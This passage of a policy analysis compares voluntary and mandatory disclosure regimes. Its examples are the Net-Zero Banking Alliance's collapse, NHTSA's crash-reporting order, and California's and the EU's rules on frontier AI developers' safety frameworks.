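In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) provide the most useful evidence on when companies keep such promises. They studied a sample of American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, and tested which sites improved their compliance after promising to look for their own violations. The sites made this promise under an EPA policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct violations.

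Short and Toffel found that sites were more likely to keep their promises when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when the sites had made those promises without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises, which is discouraging for sponsors that hope to reform the worst performers. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement.

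In *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky reports Short's view that activists can serve as "another set of eyeballs". Groups such as METR and the Transparency Index team play that role for disclosure schemes. They cost a sponsor nothing but depend on their own funding.

The evidence is mixed on whether a credible regulatory threat keeps companies reporting. Innes and Sam found that a recent enforcement action made a company more likely to join the 33/50 programme, but Short and Toffel found that companies under explicit threat were less likely to do what they had promised. Pressure may therefore lead reluctant companies to join. However, Short and Toffel studied threats of punishment under existing law, which differ from the prospect of a new law. In Climate Challenge, the utilities that faced more political pressure joined earlier and appear to have done more.

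A threat also takes political effort to maintain, and officials can withdraw or reverse it. In the case of the banking alliance, officials threatened companies for taking part.

### The rise and fall of the banking alliance

The alliance started in April 2021 with 43 banks and had 144, from 44 countries, by its 2024 report. Membership more than tripled even though its rules were stricter than those of most voluntary schemes, so strict rules did not deter banks while the political climate was friendly.

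The Net-Zero Banking Alliance was already worried about losing members in early 2024. BusinessLIVE's *UN-backed bank group seeks to avoid departures with new climate guidelines* (2024) described proposals for more disclosure without a requirement to co-ordinate action as a compromise meant to keep banks from leaving. That March, members voted to extend their targets to capital markets business, which means helping clients issue bonds and shares. According to the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (2024), this work was the largest source of attributable emissions for some banks. Banks that did a lot of this work had until November 2025 to update their targets.

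Goldman Sachs left on 6 December 2024, a month after Donald Trump's election, according to ClimaTalk's *Dropouts*. Wells Fargo followed two weeks later, and Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan had left by early January. Banking Dive found only three American members remaining, all small. Five large Canadian banks left next, followed by five of the six Japanese members and Macquarie of Australia.

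Trade Treasury Payments counted 18 departures from the alliance between October 2024 and July 2025, or about one in eight members. Headcount understates the loss, because Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo made up under 3% of the members but held about $8.7 trillion in assets, roughly 12% of the alliance's total.

In April 2025 the remaining members of the Net Zero Banking Alliance voted to loosen its terms. Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals* compares the old and new terms.

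| | 2024 rules | April 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Setting targets | Mandatory for members | Recommended |
| Warming limit to aim for | 1.5°C | Well below 2°C, "striving for" 1.5°C |
| Target for 2030 | Required, at the latest | Recommended |

The chair said that 90% of members supported the reforms and hoped that they would attract more banks. Triodos, a Dutch bank that specialises in sustainable lending, left on the day of the announcement and called the new terms "watered down". HSBC and Barclays left that summer. In late August the steering group asked members to vote on replacing the alliance with guidance that any bank could use. On 3 October, Insurance Journal (2025) reported that members had voted to close the alliance immediately. The guidance remains available.

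### Politics or paperwork

The order of departures is the first evidence for political pressure. Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo joined in October 2021, the same month as the Italian banks Intesa Sanpaolo and UniCredit. All five faced the same rules and the same 36-month date, October 2024. The three American banks left within about three months of that date. The early waves of departures came from North America, Japan and Australia, a regional pattern that the rules alone cannot explain.

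American banks could also get out of a Texas state review by leaving the alliance. Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, had opened a review of several financial companies in October 2023, according to ESG Dive. A 2021 state law barred Texas from doing business with companies that limited their dealings with the fossil fuel industry. His office announced that it had closed its review of Wells Fargo after the bank left the alliance, and that it would close those of Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan for the same reason. Some members of Congress had also alleged that membership broke antitrust law. Yet the Texas review had been open for more than a year before anyone left, so the election probably mattered because it made the threats more believable.

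Some evidence also suggests that banks left because the rules were burdensome. Three of the six large American banks had just reached the deadline for their full set of targets, and in May 2024 Goldman Sachs had targets for only three industries. The capital markets rule would have affected Wall Street banks more than most members. Hans Stegeman, the chief economist of Triodos, argued that banks retreat "when climate commitments bite". But the targets became recommendations in April 2025, before HSBC and Barclays left. If the burden had been the main cause, departures should have slowed after that change.

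A third explanation is that membership was never worth much. An article republished by Changemakr Asia, based on interviews with more than 80 people in finance, activism and the oil and gas industry, argues that the net-zero alliances made little business sense and that banks needed little pressure to leave. This explains why so few resisted.

Share prices offer a partial test. Hartanto and colleagues examined 102 listed banks between December 2024 and August 2025 and found that leaving had no meaningful effect on a bank's share price on average. The reaction was more positive for American banks, which fits the political explanation. Shares of banks that stayed fell on several exit dates, as the club account predicts. The study's evidence was consistent with both political and cost motives.

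Politics best explains which banks left first and when. The others had little commercial reason to stay, and the benefits shrank each month as the alliance's reputation suffered. Loosening the terms drove out a committed member and did not keep the large ones, although a scheme that was looser from the start might have survived. Many banks continued to develop transition plans, according to ClimaTalk, so disclosure did not necessarily end with the alliance, but the banks lost the common timetable that made their reports comparable.

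### Crash reports under a federal order

In June 2021, while both of its voluntary schemes were running, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes. The law behind this Standing General Order lets the agency demand reports from any person, but the order applies only to the companies that NHTSA names and serves with it. These include developers and operators of automated driving systems, and makers of cars with level 2 driver assistance, which can steer and control speed while the driver supervises.

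Under the current terms in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), a crash counts if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began.

| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
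| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report for this alone |
| Lesser property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, or the company's vehicle was the only one involved or struck something | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

Companies named in the order cannot withhold a report because they consider silence "appropriate". NHTSA expects 9,574 responses a year, or about 26 a day, which is roughly the number of VSSAs that companies published in that scheme's first seven years. A crash report is much shorter than a VSSA and takes about two hours to prepare, but the order still accounts for 19,208 hours of work a year, eight times NHTSA's forecast for the VSSA.

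The crash data have well-known faults. Companies must report alleged crashes before anyone has verified them. A company whose cars transmit crash data automatically learns of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, so good monitoring can make a company look less safe. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold some details as confidential. Under earlier versions of the order, several companies could report the same crash. The reports also omit the distance driven, which is needed to calculate crash rates. NHTSA refused requests to add it, saying the order was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies.

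### How the mandate narrowed

NHTSA amended the order in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025. The 2025 version cut the most, and NHTSA's estimate of the yearly work fell by 39%, from 31,319 hours. The agency made six kinds of change:

- It moved the most urgent reports to a five-day deadline, ending the one-day deadline, and made less severe ones monthly.
- It narrowed the range of reportable crashes, mainly by excluding some minor ones.
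- It stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they had different information.
- It ended scheduled updates when there was nothing new to add.
- It ended the monthly report from companies that had no crashes.
- It removed questions from the form that it did not consider critical to safety.

Some of these cuts do the public no harm, since duplicate reports only add confusion. Others remove useful information. A monthly report of no crashes distinguishes a company with a clean month from one that has stopped reporting. Without it, readers have the same difficulty as users of the AV TEST map. The new damage threshold also makes crash counts from before and after the change hard to compare, because a fall in reported minor crashes after 2025 may reflect only the new rules.

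The number of companies named in the order fell from about 114 to 106. Companies cannot resign from the order, and NHTSA says it expects to remove some because they close or merge. A similar fall in a voluntary scheme might suggest lost interest.

The legal basis for reporting also has to be renewed. NHTSA's three-year approval from the White House budget office dated from 6 March 2023. On 4 March 2026, NHTSA asked to extend a current approval (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026). By late May it was asking for a "reinstatement", which suggests that the approval had lapsed. Nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid approval number, so a company could in principle have used the gap to resist. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

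During the renewal, one commenter asked NHTSA to drop level 2 systems, and others asked it to add near-misses or independent verification. NHTSA rejected all of these requests, arguing that near-misses would increase the burden and that verification would delay reports it wants while the evidence is fresh. The mandate has kept covered companies reporting serious crashes but reduced what they report about lesser ones.

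### Legal minimums for AI developers

The law can set a minimum without dictating what a company does. Braithwaite's *Enforced Self-Regulation* proposed that each company write its own rules, which a regulator would approve or send back. Breaking the approved rules would be an offence. California has adopted much of this idea for AI.

The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and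 the role of outside evaluators. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The act makes the main Seoul promise a legal duty and adds a recurring deadline. It leaves out Braithwaite's approval step, so a company with a vague framework can comply if the framework covers the required subjects and the company follows it. Companies may also redact trade secrets and security details.

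The European Union took a different route. Its AI Act has placed binding duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with them. A company that does not sign must still comply, but has to prove it by other means. The code has three chapters:

- **Transparency.** Signatories keep a standard set of documentation on each model for regulators and for companies that build on it.
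- **Copyright.** Signatories adopt a policy for respecting copyright, including when they collect material from the web.
- **Safety and security.** Developers of the most powerful models write a safety framework and send reports on each model to the EU's AI Office.

Much of this information goes to officials or business customers and never reaches the public, so the code can make regulators better informed without making companies look more open to anyone else.

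The first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the initial list.

Early evidence of compliance is limited. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher on the Transparency Index, mostly because they disclosed more about what happens after a model's release. Seven of the 13 companies in the index signed the whole code, and their scores average 49, compared with 31 for the other six. Without IBM's 95, the signatories' average falls to 42. Five of the seven also wrote their own reports for the index, compared with two of the other six, so the code may have attracted companies that were already more willing to answer questions. The index came out in December 2025, too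 soon for the code to have changed much.

In December 2025, Anthropic responded to California's act before it took effect by publishing a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The law enforces the framework, but the policy remains voluntary, and two months later Anthropic removed the policy's promise to pause. A company with two such documents can put its more ambitious promises in the one that no one can enforce.

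The first public dispute followed in February 2026. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the act by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI rated as a high cybersecurity risk, without the safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when a model could also act autonomously for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. Since 2026, a company that breaks its own framework may be violating the law and not only a promise, which gives companies a reason to write more clearly or to promise less.

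### What voluntary schemes do better

Supporters of voluntary schemes point first to their speed. NHTSA launched the VSSA by issuing guidance, and the White House had commitments from seven AI companies more than two years before California's act took effect. NHTSA had still not turned its crash order into a regulation after five years, but it issued the order itself quickly because it already had the power to do so. Speed is a strong argument only where no agency has such a power, and even then it is weaker if the scheme removes the urgency to pass a law, as the Department of Energy suggested Climate Challenge might.

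Voluntary schemes also let companies experiment before anyone knows what a good rule would be. According to the banking alliance, no bank had a 2030 target for an industry in line with the 1.5°C limit when the alliance began. By 2024, 118 members had disclosed targets. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote safety frameworks before any government asked for one, and California then required something similar. Companies can also use this freedom to retreat, as xAI did. Requiring companies to publish reasons for each change, as California does, would preserve most of the learning and make retreats easier to see.

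Voluntary schemes can sometimes collect information that laws cannot or do not. No legislature could make all 22,000 companies that respond to CDP, spread across many countries, answer the same questionnaire. NHTSA was unwilling to require companies to report near-misses, but a company might share them voluntarily if it trusted the recipient. But having members in 44 countries did not protect the banking alliance from politics in one of them. Companies that report voluntarily can also report only good news, as the utilities did in the 1605(b) register.

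Compulsory reports may turn into boilerplate if lawyers write them to satisfy the law while revealing as little as possible. California's act may encourage this, since a company can be penalised for breaking its own framework and so has a reason to promise little in it. However, voluntary reports are often just as vague, including some VSSAs and most of the first Hiroshima answers.

The kind of question companies are asked matters more than whether they have to answer it. On NHTSA's crash form, they report whether an airbag deployed and whether the system was engaged, which leaves little room for stock phrases. A safety framework can't be reduced to such simple facts, so a regulator would need to send weak documents back, which is Braithwaite's missing step. That takes staff who can judge the documents and a willingness to do so, which NHTSA has not shown with the VSSA.
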